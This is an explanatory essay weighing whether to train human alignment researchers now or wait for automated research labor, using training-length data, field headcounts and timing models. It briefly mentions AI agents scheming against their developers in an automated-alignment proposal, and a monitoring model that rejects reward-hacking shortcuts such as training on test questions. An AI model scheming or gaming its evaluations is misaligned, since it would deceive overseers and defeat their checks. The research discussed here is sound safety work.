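# Whether to train human alignment researchers now or wait for automated research labor

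## What is being decided, and who decides it?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check whether they do. People enter the field through courses, mentored programmes and doctorates, which take from a few months to most of a decade. AI systems have now begun to do some of the research. Anyone about to spend years or money on training a new researcher therefore has to ask whether the training will be worth it, or whether it would be better to wait and leave the work to AI.

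Much of the answer depends on *training time* and the *automation date*. Training time is the years between starting to train and doing useful independent research. The automation date is when AI becomes able to do a trained researcher's work just as well without the researcher. Nobody knows that date, so people argue from *timelines*, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability and are best given as probability distributions. If the automation date falls long after the training ends, training a researcher is an ordinary investment in skill. If it falls before, the newly trained person may find that the job is gone or has become a different one.

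### One piece of research, from question to result

A chatbot that gives in to a user's mistaken belief is sycophantic. An alignment researcher might ask whether extra training can fix this in a particular model without making it worse at everything else. Finding out is usually slow, because the researcher has to read what others have tried, pick a method, build training data, train the model, test it, and repeat. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to automated researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. An *automated researcher* is an AI system, or a group of them, that carries out research tasks with little or no human help. The study used five agents working in parallel, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the AI company Anthropic.

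People set the problem. They chose a small open model to repair, picked several public benchmarks of sycophancy (standard tests with an automatic score), and kept one further test hidden from the agents. After that each agent repeated the same cycle:

1. Read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of what the other agents had tried.
2. Choose a method and write a short paper describing it, before seeing any result.
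3. Submit the code to a monitoring model, which rejects shortcuts such as training on the test questions.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator and post the score.

For each benchmark the evaluator computes the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

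A model that starts at 0.40 and reaches 0.55 has closed a quarter of its gap to 1.0. The evaluator then takes the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, so a method scores zero overall unless the model improves on every one. It also disqualifies a method that clearly damages the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents worked on this for up to 48 hours. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods relied on the same idea, which was to have the model produce its own answers that stay truthful under pressure and then train it on them. In two single runs, the full set-up closed about 23% and 29% of the gap. The top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test.

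Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. Chen and colleagues paid $150 an hour to the human researchers whose ideas they collected for comparison. At those rates, five agents running for two days cost $960, excluding processors, and one person working the full eight hours allowed cost $1,200. Prices like these make *AI research labor* attractive. The term means the total research work done by AI systems, which is paid for through spending on computing power instead of salaries.

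The example is favorable to automation in one respect, because people had already decided what counted as sycophancy and which tests to trust. Much alignment research has no score to optimize. For example, no benchmark settles how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors. Even for building new benchmarks, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that humans still play a pivotal part in finding ideas. The sycophancy experiment's first author did the work through the Anthropic Fellows Program, which also trains people.

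### Where the plan to automate came from

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed the idea in its current form in 2022, in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike's version was an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel, and because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one. Leike also argued for automation on economic grounds, since the field had more promising projects than people to carry them out, and automation would let an organisation turn money into progress by buying computing power. He acknowledged the danger that a system able to do this research might speed up AI development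 in general even more.

A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* thought that getting good research out of early AI systems mattered about as much as doing the research directly. The commenter saw the many ways delegation could fail as a reason to do some of the work in advance, and added that doing a lot of alignment research might be a good way to learn to automate it.

A year later the proposal became company policy. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it at great scale. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The same announcement invited machine learning researchers and engineers to apply for jobs on the project.

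The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike said publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. The team's end is weak evidence about the idea itself, since the dispute was over priorities, not results. Leike went to Anthropic, and the plan continued to develop. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) outlines a recent version, in which copies of one AI agent work with human researchers on how to align the next, more capable agent, and people hand over more of the research with each generation. Each round ends with an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, that is, not secretly working against its developers. The process only works if the first agent is not scheming either.

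### The route into the field

Most newcomers start with a short course and then apply for a *fellowship*, a mentored research programme that prepares people for safety jobs and usually lasts about three months. The lengths below come mainly from BlueDot's course page, *Technical AI Safety*, and cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of ways into the field. The PhD lengths are typical for each country.

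| Stage | What it involves | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | Reading, writing and group discussion | About 30 hours, over six days or six weeks |
| Bootcamp (ARENA) | Engineering skills for alignment work | 4–5 weeks |
| Fellowship (ERA, MATS, LASR) | One research project with a mentor | 10–13 weeks |
| Longer fellowship (Astra) | Full-time move into safety work | 5 months |
| Fellowship extension (MATS) | More time with a mentor | 6–12 months |
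| Residency (MATS) | A salaried researcher's own agenda | 6–24 months |
| PhD | Original research under a supervisor | 3–4 years in Britain, usually 5–6 in the United States |
| First job, then supervising others | Research for an employer | No fixed term; usually several years |

Hardly anyone goes through all of these. Someone who takes the course part-time and does MATS, the largest fellowship, with the longest extension trains for a little under a year and a half. An American PhD followed by two or three years of work before supervising anyone takes seven to nine years. The field is so young that the 28 "experienced" researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues averaged only two and a half years in AI safety.

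Waiting for a place adds to the total time. Applications for the MATS fellowship that runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027 closed on 6 September 2026, more than four months before it starts. Acceptance rates at the selective full-time programmes are also low, at roughly 3–10% according to cleverhack.

Even a short fellowship takes up a lot of other people's time. MATS's *Summer 2026* programme planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Short programmes also do not suit every problem. MATS justifies its residency on the grounds that foundational questions, such as how to oversee systems too advanced for humans to review, often take years of sustained work.

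### How many people there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the best recent count, puts the field at about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. Its author listed the known organisations and estimated each one's staff after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, but describes these estimates as intuitive guesses. The technical figure had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would be near 730 in 2026.

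The true number is probably higher. The count leaves out people who do alignment work alongside other research, and one reader noticed that each new edition revises the earlier years upward. The reader calculated from that pattern that the true figure may be 50–100% higher than the current one. Counts inside the companies depend just as heavily on who qualifies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's figure as roughly 373 people, out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

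The flow of trainees is very large compared with any of these numbers. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites an estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will train in 2026 alone. Some people take more than one fellowship, so there are fewer individuals than places. Still, one year's places outnumber the whole technical field as counted in 2025, even if the true size is twice that count.

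### What "waiting" can mean

People who recommend waiting for AI may mean any of three policies, and it's easy to argue for one with reasons that only support another.

*Not training new people* means closing or shrinking fellowships, or advising students to do something else. Research would not necessarily slow down right away, because existing researchers would continue, with AI doing more of their work.

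*Postponing the research itself* means leaving a problem alone until AI can solve it with fewer resources. An organisation could do this and still train people, for instance by having fellows practise on problems chosen for their training value.

*Saving money to buy AI research labor later* is mainly a choice for funders. It assumes that somebody will be able to spend the money well later, which isn't guaranteed. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for the funder Coefficient Giving, a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that person the money would usually sit in an account. So some saving already happens without anyone having chosen it as a strategy.

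A student who turns down a PhD to start research work next month is choosing which training to take, not waiting in any of these senses. A short timeline can favour that choice as easily as it can favour doing nothing.

### Who decides, and what each can lose

A person choosing a career has one working life and cannot hedge. If they train and automation arrives before they finish, they lose years and the pay they could have earned, and employers may no longer want their skills. If they hold back and turn out to be wrong, the field still needs people, the work may be more urgent than ever, and they are a year and a half, or eight years, from being able to do it.

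An employer, whether an AI company, a nonprofit or a government institute, can choose whom to hire. Taking on a beginner requires a salary and senior staff's attention, and the attention is often the greater burden. If the employer hires beginners and automation comes early, senior staff will have taught them work that software soon does for a few dollars an hour. If it stops hiring too early, it may have plenty of AI research labor but too few people who can tell good results from bad ones.

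Funders and programmes decide for many people at once. They do *capacity-building*, also called field-building, which means bringing people into a field and training them. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, a member of the team reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. MATS pays its fellows a stipend of $6,400 a month and gives those in technical streams up to $16,000 a month for computing. Over a programme of under three months, that comes to about $17,000 in stipend and up to about $43,000 in computing, and MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. Computing can therefore already cost more than the stipend. Funders who pay for training now risk AI replacing the researchers they trained, while those who save their money risk having nobody to hire later, since higher pay will not turn a beginner into a senior researcher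 within a few months.

The people deciding also get much of their advice from organisations with a stake in the answer. 80,000 Hours recommends capacity-building as one of the most important careers in the field, and it does that work itself with money from Coefficient Giving. Its staff know the field well, but they are not neutral about whether the field should keep training people.

### The two positions

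Those who favor training people now see AI as a *complement* to trained researchers that makes them more valuable. They think automated research will need people with *research taste*, the ability to choose promising questions and experiments without constant guidance, and people who can check whether the results are right. Because training is slow and the date of automation is uncertain, they would rather have these people too early than too late.

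People who favor waiting see AI as a *substitute* for trained researchers that lowers their value. They expect AI research labor to become so cheap and plentiful that anything a newly trained person could contribute before then will look small. They think money and working years should go to whatever will matter most once that labor arrives, and to making sure it can be trusted.

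## Why is the same work worth more at one time than at another?

Waiting only makes sense if a researcher's hour, or a donor's dollar, will do more good later than now. In July 2014, well before AI could do any research, the philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* described five ways in which timing changes the value of work. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and Ord's main example was AI.

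### Ord's five factors

One of the five, which Ord calls *nearsightedness*, favors waiting. The further off a problem is, the harder it is to tell what it will look like or what will help. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe might find that another risk mattered more, that policy would have achieved more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Someone who started later, knowing more, could have avoided the mistake.

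The other four favor acting early. *Course setting* means checking whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and, if so, changing it. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one particular risk when it should be training people who can work on several. The sooner its members notice, the fewer people they train for the wrong job.

*Self-improvement* is worth more early because it leaves more time to use the result, which is why people usually get a degree at the start of a career. Ord counts an improvement as self-improvement only if it lasts and needs little upkeep.

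*Growth* means using work now to have more people or money later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labor after two or three decades. Recruiting can do far better. Ord thought one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Growth levels off once the people who are easiest to interest have joined. Growing too fast can also change a movement's values or make it collapse.

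*Serial depth* matters when work comes in stages that cannot overlap, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. If one discovery has to come before the next, hiring many researchers in the final year will not make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this reason, because examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord thought that specific research done early might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. One reason was that people may later build tools that make the work easier, which is an early form of the argument for leaving questions to future AI. Early work on growth or course setting, however, might be worth ten times as much as later work, though Ord offered no data for either number. Ord also made an exception for early specific research that shows whether a risk is real, wins academic respect for the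 field or attracts recruits, because it improves the field's direction and speeds up its growth.

### Training depends on a long working life

Training is self-improvement for the person trained and growth for the field, which gains years of work and, eventually, someone who can train others. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for training than for a piece of research, because a person can switch topics when the problem changes. Ord's scheme therefore favors training people early and leaving most of the specific research for later.

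This assumes that a trained person stays useful for years. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. Someone who spent a year and a half on courses and fellowships in 2014 could expect to use the skills for more than 90% of the remaining time. If the automation date is three years away, the same training would use up half the time, and an American PhD would end too late to help.

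Growth is also limited because new researchers must become good enough to supervise before they can train others, and few such rounds fit into a decade. The upkeep condition is also harder to meet when researchers' tools change every few months. Ord's reasoning can still hold under these conditions, but the conclusion about training may not. Ord returned to AI forecasts in a 2026 essay, *Broad Timelines*.

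### Preparing for AI that comes soon

Ord argued from median dates, while Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considered uncertainty about the date. If AI comes early, only people already working on the problem can do anything about it, whereas many more will have had a chance to prepare if it comes late. Those already working also have a better idea of what would help in the early case, so nearsightedness is a weaker objection to research aimed at that case.

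Cotton-Barratt put this into a simple model. "Soon" meant within 20 years and "later" meant in the 50 years after that. Since nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, the model assumes that each doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work then matters less the more work everyone else will do. The comparison becomes:

value of "soon" work / value of "later" work = relative likelihood × relative accuracy of today's work × (total resources if later / total resources if soon)

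The median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that AI was about 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that today's work was 1.5 times as well aimed at the early case, and that the later problem would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 3.3, which makes extra work on the early scenario about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, even though the early scenario is less likely. A second model, which counts only how work attracts more work, instead makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

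The estimates varied enough to change the answer. Estimates of the ratio of resources ranged from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4, with the other estimates kept at their medians, even the first model favors the later problem. Cotton-Barratt concluded only tentatively that the field should pay more attention to early scenarios.

The length of a training programme affects when it is useful. Cotton-Barratt warned that encouraging people into AI safety careers could take decades to produce results, so it is better suited to a late arrival of advanced AI. A three-month fellowship can help whether AI arrives early or late. The period described as "soon" in 2015 runs until 2035, so much of today's argument about automation concerns dates within it.

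The same model can also be used to argue for waiting, although Cotton-Barratt did not use it that way. Suppose automated researchers do ten times as much useful work as people before the solution is needed. Total work is then eleven times as large, and one more year of human research is worth an eleventh as much as it would be without them. This holds only if the automated researchers arrive in time, do the same kind of work and can be trusted.

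### A model of when to spend

Funders have their own version of the timing problem because money, unlike working hours, can be saved for years. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to solve it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can do.

The model has a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI development, and invests the rest. Simplified, and with the default numbers, the three stocks change like this:

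yearly change in money = investment returns − spending

yearly change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

yearly change in influence = (spending on influence)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × competition factor − 25% of existing influence

The exponents on spending represent diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget adds only 23% to the research produced that year. Research slowly goes out of date, while influence fades quickly, for example because other AI developers overtake the ones the funder knows. The competition factor makes influence more expensive as more groups seek it.

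Research and influence together make up "preparedness", and the chance of success depends on it along an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (preparedness − midpoint)))

At low preparedness extra work barely helps. Around the midpoint it helps a great deal, and beyond that the gains shrink again. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the model weights each year's chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives in that year:

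overall chance = sum over all years of P(AGI arrives that year) × chance of success that year

The full version also discounts later years by 2% a year, mainly for other disasters. Cook and Corlouer then searched for the spending schedule that makes the total as high as possible. These are the approximate best rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital per year:

| How hard success is | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
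|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were actually spending 3% at most. Shorter timelines call for faster spending because money left unspent when AGI arrives has done nothing to prepare for it. A harder problem means spending more if AGI is expected around 2030, but less if it is expected in 2040 or 2050. With the later dates, a funder on the flat early part of the S-curve has decades to let the money grow until it is enough to reach the steep part.

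How much the schedule matters also varies. Compared with a steady 4% a year, the best schedule raised the overall chance of success by 39% when difficulty was medium and the median was 2030, but by under 2% when the problem was hard and the median was 2050. When a later addition to the article allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs at once, the best fixed rate was only 4–6% a year. That estimate may be more useful, although it comes from few simulation runs.

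The model's inputs are out of date. In October 2022, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 2040. The estimate of available money included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month. The model also has around 40 adjustable settings, and Cook said that each got at least five minutes of thought, "sometimes no more". The percentages are no guide for a funder in 2026, but the way they change with timelines and difficulty is more likely to remain valid.

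### Does the model allow for cheap AI labor?

Cook and Corlouer also modelled a "fire alarm", when funders learn that AGI is about to arrive. If funders could spend 10% of their money during a six-month warning, the overall chance of success rose by 36%. If they could spend 20% during a year's warning, it rose by 56%. Surprisingly, funders who expected a warning did best by spending faster before it came.

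Part of the reason may be the model's assumptions about the warning period. A tenfold increase in spending during that period produces only 12% more research. Doing more research beforehand helps considerably more. Cook and Corlouer expected panic and secrecy, and thought that only a few highly skilled people, perhaps inside the leading AI lab, would be able to do anything useful.

People who favor waiting expect research labor to be plentiful later. Cook and Corlouer listed as a limitation that their model doesn't link AI progress to research. They suggested that users who expect capable AI assistants should raise the returns during the warning period, or let research become cheaper over time. They didn't think this would change the results much, but their reported spending rates include neither adjustment.

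A small calculation with their exponent of 0.3 suggests it could matter a lot. Suppose a funder splits a budget between now and one later period of equal length, earns no interest, and is sure AGI won't arrive in between. With constant prices, the best split is half and half. If research labor becomes ten times cheaper, but extra labor still runs into the same diminishing returns, the funder should spend about 27% now. If every later dollar instead yields ten times as much *finished* research, the share to spend now falls below 4%. The best split therefore depends on the price of AI labor and, to a large extent, on whether adding more of it brings the same diminishing returns as adding more people.

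The model also can't help a funder who is deciding about training to judge whether AI is a substitute for trained people or a complement to them. Its stock of research combines technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers, and safe AI models that the funder controls into a single number, so a researcher and an AI system that does the same job are interchangeable in the model. The 3% yearly loss applies to the researchers' skills too. At that rate skills take 23 years to lose half their value, which amounts to Ord's assumption about a long working life.

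Cook and Corlouer's alternate model is closer to the choice between training and research. It separates capacity that grows, such as people, skills and trust, from direct work that soon goes out of date. With a median of 2040 or 2050, the funder should use at most about 3% of this capacity a year for direct work, and with a median of 2030, between 5% and 10%. The rest should be used to build more capacity. But Cook and Corlouer assumed that capacity grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%, which is optimistic for a field that needs experienced people to teach beginners.

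*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gets a similar result from a simpler model. When a reader asked how the model would work for labor, its author replied that labor can't be saved, except by turning it into money and back. Capacity-building is the closest thing to an investment. With a 20% yearly return on capacity-building and a median AGI date around 2050, the adapted model allocated all labor to capacity-building until 2050. The author wasn't sure the adaptation was correct, and a 2050 median leaves much more time for compounding than many people now expect.

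### When to put AI labor on safety research

Buying AI research labor raises a timing question of its own, because a lab has to decide when to use its computing power for safety. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studied this for a period of 18 months that begins once AI can automate coding. A lab divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. It starts with 50%, 5% and 45%. Danger increases with capability, and safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger:

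danger per month = (danger at that level of capability and speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Knowledge gained in the first month helps for the whole period, so it is worth much more than knowledge gained in the last month. Customers, however, get more out of computing power late in the period, when the models are better. Gan proves that under these conditions the lab should do its safety research early, relative to the computing power it gives customers. The order can reverse only if safety research becomes more than about 3.16 times as productive over the period, and even then it may not.

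In Gan's scenario, taking computing power from customers early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Gan presents these figures as consequences of one set of assumptions, most of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 3.16 threshold also depends on the assumption that a given *share* of computing power produces the same amount of safety knowledge however much the total grows. This matters for AI labor because much of its appeal is that more computing power provides more of it. If safety research benefits from the growth in computing power, one of the reasons for doing it early weakens, though early knowledge still protects for longer.

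A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), looks at a lab that can pause for a year to focus on safety. Even when safety research became three times as productive over the period, the best time to start the pause did not change. Waiting helped only if stronger models made research more productive *and* knowledge gained early would have faded before it was needed. Something similar plausibly applies to training researchers. Better AI tools may make alignment research quicker to learn two years from now, but that is a weak reason to delay training if what people learn today will still be useful then.

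### How fast should funders spend now?

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, revisits Cotton-Barratt's question using current forecasts. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People who can already do useful work probably reduce the risk of an AI takeover most by preparing for the shorter timelines. For funders, the 2035 timeline looks better. By 2027 there would be too little time to train and settle in new researchers, so funders would have more money than people able to use it. By 2035 the field could have grown, and funders might also have a long period when they could hire as many human-level AI researchers as they could pay for. On this rough analysis, training researchers and saving money for later do well in the same worlds, so a funder can't choose between them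 just by expecting a longer timeline.

The philosopher Will MacAskill has made the case for saving. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Tom Davidson discuss holding most philanthropic money until AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. Investments might grow 10 to 100 times by then, and AI that fully replaces human workers would remove the difficulty of hiring. But MacAskill worries that giving money away well may require real-world lessons that have to come one after another. That sequence is another example of Ord's serial depth, which more AI labor would not shorten.

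In a draft, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from the funding platform Manifund, argues for 30–50%, mainly because other donors hold AI shares too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all giving. If they wait until their investment has grown tenfold, other donors' investments will have grown as well, and $10 billion might be 1% of a year's giving. The reply also argues that organisations need calendar time to work out what they are good at, and that donors need practice at giving. The example assumes that a donor's impact depends on their share of all giving, which is reasonable while good projects are scarce but less so if AI labor creates many more.

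Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, increased its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It attributes the urgency to shorter timelines and the time organisations need to hire and expand, and it values resources received today above those that arrive in two years. The statement is partly a recruiting appeal, but a funder that could hold on to its money has little reason to exaggerate the disadvantages of waiting.

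Far more philanthropic money may become available. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicts that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organisations. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. If even part of this reaches alignment research, money will become less scarce relative to people who can use it, which favors training some of those people beforehand.

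The money could also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that funding might matter much less in that world. But a crash would probably coincide with slower AI progress, so the field would depend on human researchers for longer, with less money to train them. Researchers who are already trained are a better hedge against that outcome than savings held in AI shares, which would lose value in a crash.

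## How much do forecasts of AI progress lower the return to training?

Training delays a person's research, and the automation date limits how long that research can matter. If two people have equal ability, and one starts alignment research today while the other trains first, the second has fewer useful years and must get more done in each to match the first. The *break-even multiplier* is how many times more productive training must make a person to be worth the time it takes.

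### The basic calculation

Suppose the person who starts today produces one unit of useful research a year until automation, and nothing of value afterwards. The person who trains produces nothing for L years and then k units a year until automation. Suppose also that automation is equally likely to arrive in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already. If M is the median time to the automation date, the chance that people are still needed halves every M years:

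chance that automation has not arrived after t years = 2^(−t/M)

With a median of four years, there is a 50% chance that people are still needed after four years and a 25% chance after eight.

Adding up this chance over all future years gives the number of useful years that the person starting today can expect. The sum is M / ln 2, or about 1.44 × M. A trainee who finishes before automation can expect the same number of years from that point on, because the yearly chance hasn't changed. The probability of finishing in time is 2^(−L/M). So:

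expected output without training = 1.44 × M

expected output with training = k × 2^(−L/M) × 1.44 × M

The two are equal when k is

break-even multiplier = 2^(L/M)

| Training | M = 2 years | M = 4 years | M = 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship (3 months) | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Course, fellowship and longest extension (about 1.5 years) | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.09 |
| PhD (5 years) | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

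To be worth the trainee's time, a PhD has to make someone almost six times as productive if the median forecast is two years away, but only a third more productive if it is 12 years away. A fellowship only has to make its fellows 9% more productive even with the two-year median, so forecasts hardly affect whether it is worth a trainee's time. Waiting for a place raises that threshold. Seven months pass between the application deadline for the next MATS fellowship and its last day, and an applicant who did nothing useful in the meantime would have to become about 20% more productive with a two-year median. The formula leaves out the mentors' time and the money.

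In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen (2023) made a similar calculation while working as a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9% chance that AGI, by the site's definition, had already arrived and a 41% chance that it would arrive more than six years later. If it had not already arrived, the chance that it was more than six years away was 41/91, or 45%, so a career delayed by six years would keep 45% of its value. A PhD that took six years would be worth the delay if it slightly more than doubled a person's impact. Lawsen did not fully trust the forecast, and thought that how well a person suits a particular PhD matters much more.

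### Students also do research

PhD students usually produce research before they graduate. If a trainee is a fraction p as productive as the person who started work straight away, the break-even multiplier becomes

p + (1 − p) × 2^(L/M)

At half productivity, the figure for a PhD falls from 2.4 to 1.7 with a four-year median and from 5.7 to 3.3 with a two-year median.

Even this may undervalue the PhD, because people who skip it also spend their first years learning. Lawsen argued that a PhD replaces the most junior years of a career, which are the least productive. If a student and a new employee do equally useful work for five years, choosing the PhD loses no research in that time. The two paths are then equally good if PhD graduates are as good as people with five years' experience in a job. That would be true whether automation was two years away or twenty. So the effect of timelines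 on this decision depends on how much more a particular person would get done in a job than as a student.

A reader of Lawsen's post objected that shorter timelines should still raise the standard of personal fit, so that fewer people start PhDs. The formula supports this objection when students get less done than employees, because the PhD then has to offer a larger improvement as M falls, and fewer people will find one that does.

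### Work may be worth less in a larger field

So far, a year of research has had the same value whenever it happens before automation. But the field is growing, and an extra researcher matters less when there are more of them. If the value of a year's work falls in proportion to the size of the field, and the field grows by 20% a year, work done five years from now is worth 1/1.2^5 as much as work done today. That multiplies the PhD's break-even figure by about 2.5:

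| PhD | M = 2 years | M = 4 years | M = 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic figure | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| With 20% growth | 14 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| With 20% growth and half productivity while training | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

For people with long timelines, this adjustment matters more than automation. Even for someone sure that AI would never replace researchers, a PhD would have to make them 2.5 times as productive to break even if they did nothing useful while studying. The adjustment raises the multiple required of a fellowship by only 5%, to about 1.09 with a four-year median.

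The 20% rate is close to the 21% at which the number of technical safety researchers has recently grown, but nobody knows whether that growth will continue. The rate also leaves out automated researchers, and if they add to the same pool of work, human research could lose value much faster. A commenter on Lawsen's post estimated that, because of growth, an extra year of labor now on work such as community building would be worth 3–10 times as much as one in ten years. Lawsen agreed that the calculation should include neglectedness but replied that other omitted factors favor later work. People working just before AGI will know much better what it looks like. Research leaders may also become more valuable as the field grows, if most of the newcomers are junior people who need direction. A PhD that turns someone into a research leader would then avoid at least part of the loss in value from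 the field's growth.

### People may keep their value after automation

The results depend most on the assumption that a trained person is worth nothing once AI can do the job. If everyone already in the field instead stayed as useful as before for another five years, perhaps because employers needed them to direct and check AI systems, someone who starts now and someone who does a PhD would both gain five years. The PhD student would benefit more, because the extra years make up for those spent training. The break-even multiplier falls from 5.7 to 2.7 with a two-year median, and from 2.4 to 1.9 with a four-year median.

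Now suppose that only the person with the PhD stays useful after automation, and does so for five years. If automation arrives A years from now, someone who starts work today has A useful years. Someone who trains for five years first starts and stops five years later, so they also have A useful years. Any improvement from training is then a net gain, whenever automation arrives.

If trained people become *more* valuable after automation, short timelines can even favor the longer training. For example, let a PhD make someone 1.5 times as productive before automation and three times as productive for five years after it, while people without one become useless. Compared with starting work straight away, the PhD yields this much:

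| | M = 2 years | M = 4 years | M = 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value after automation | 0.27 | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| Three times as productive for five years after | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

In the top row, the PhD is a bad choice unless automation is far away. In the bottom row, it is always a good choice, and it is best when automation comes soonest. But the bottom row is generous to the PhD, because two or three years in a research job also teach people to direct and check work, so employers would be unlikely to keep only those with PhDs.

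The example also assumes that human work can still change the outcome for five years after automation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several dates that people mean when they talk about timelines, including when AI has taken over AI research and when it reaches a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change what happens. If these are only months apart, trained people have little time to use their new value. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that is possible. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows its development.

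### What the forecasts are about

The return to training depends on when AI can do a trained alignment researcher's work as well without that person. No prominent forecast gives a date for this, so people have to use forecasts of other events.

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, an AI company with this technology would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, said later in November that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027.

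A company could reach that point and still benefit from people, because the definition compares AI alone with people alone. A trainee needs to know whether people add anything to what AI does. The forecast also covers all AI research, most of which aims to make systems more capable. Developers can usually measure whether a system has become more capable, but many alignment questions have no agreed test. For both reasons, a trained alignment researcher might stay useful for some time after 2027 even if the forecast is right.

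OpenAI has a target rather than a forecast. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company has an "internal goal" of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and acknowledged that it might miss that goal, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

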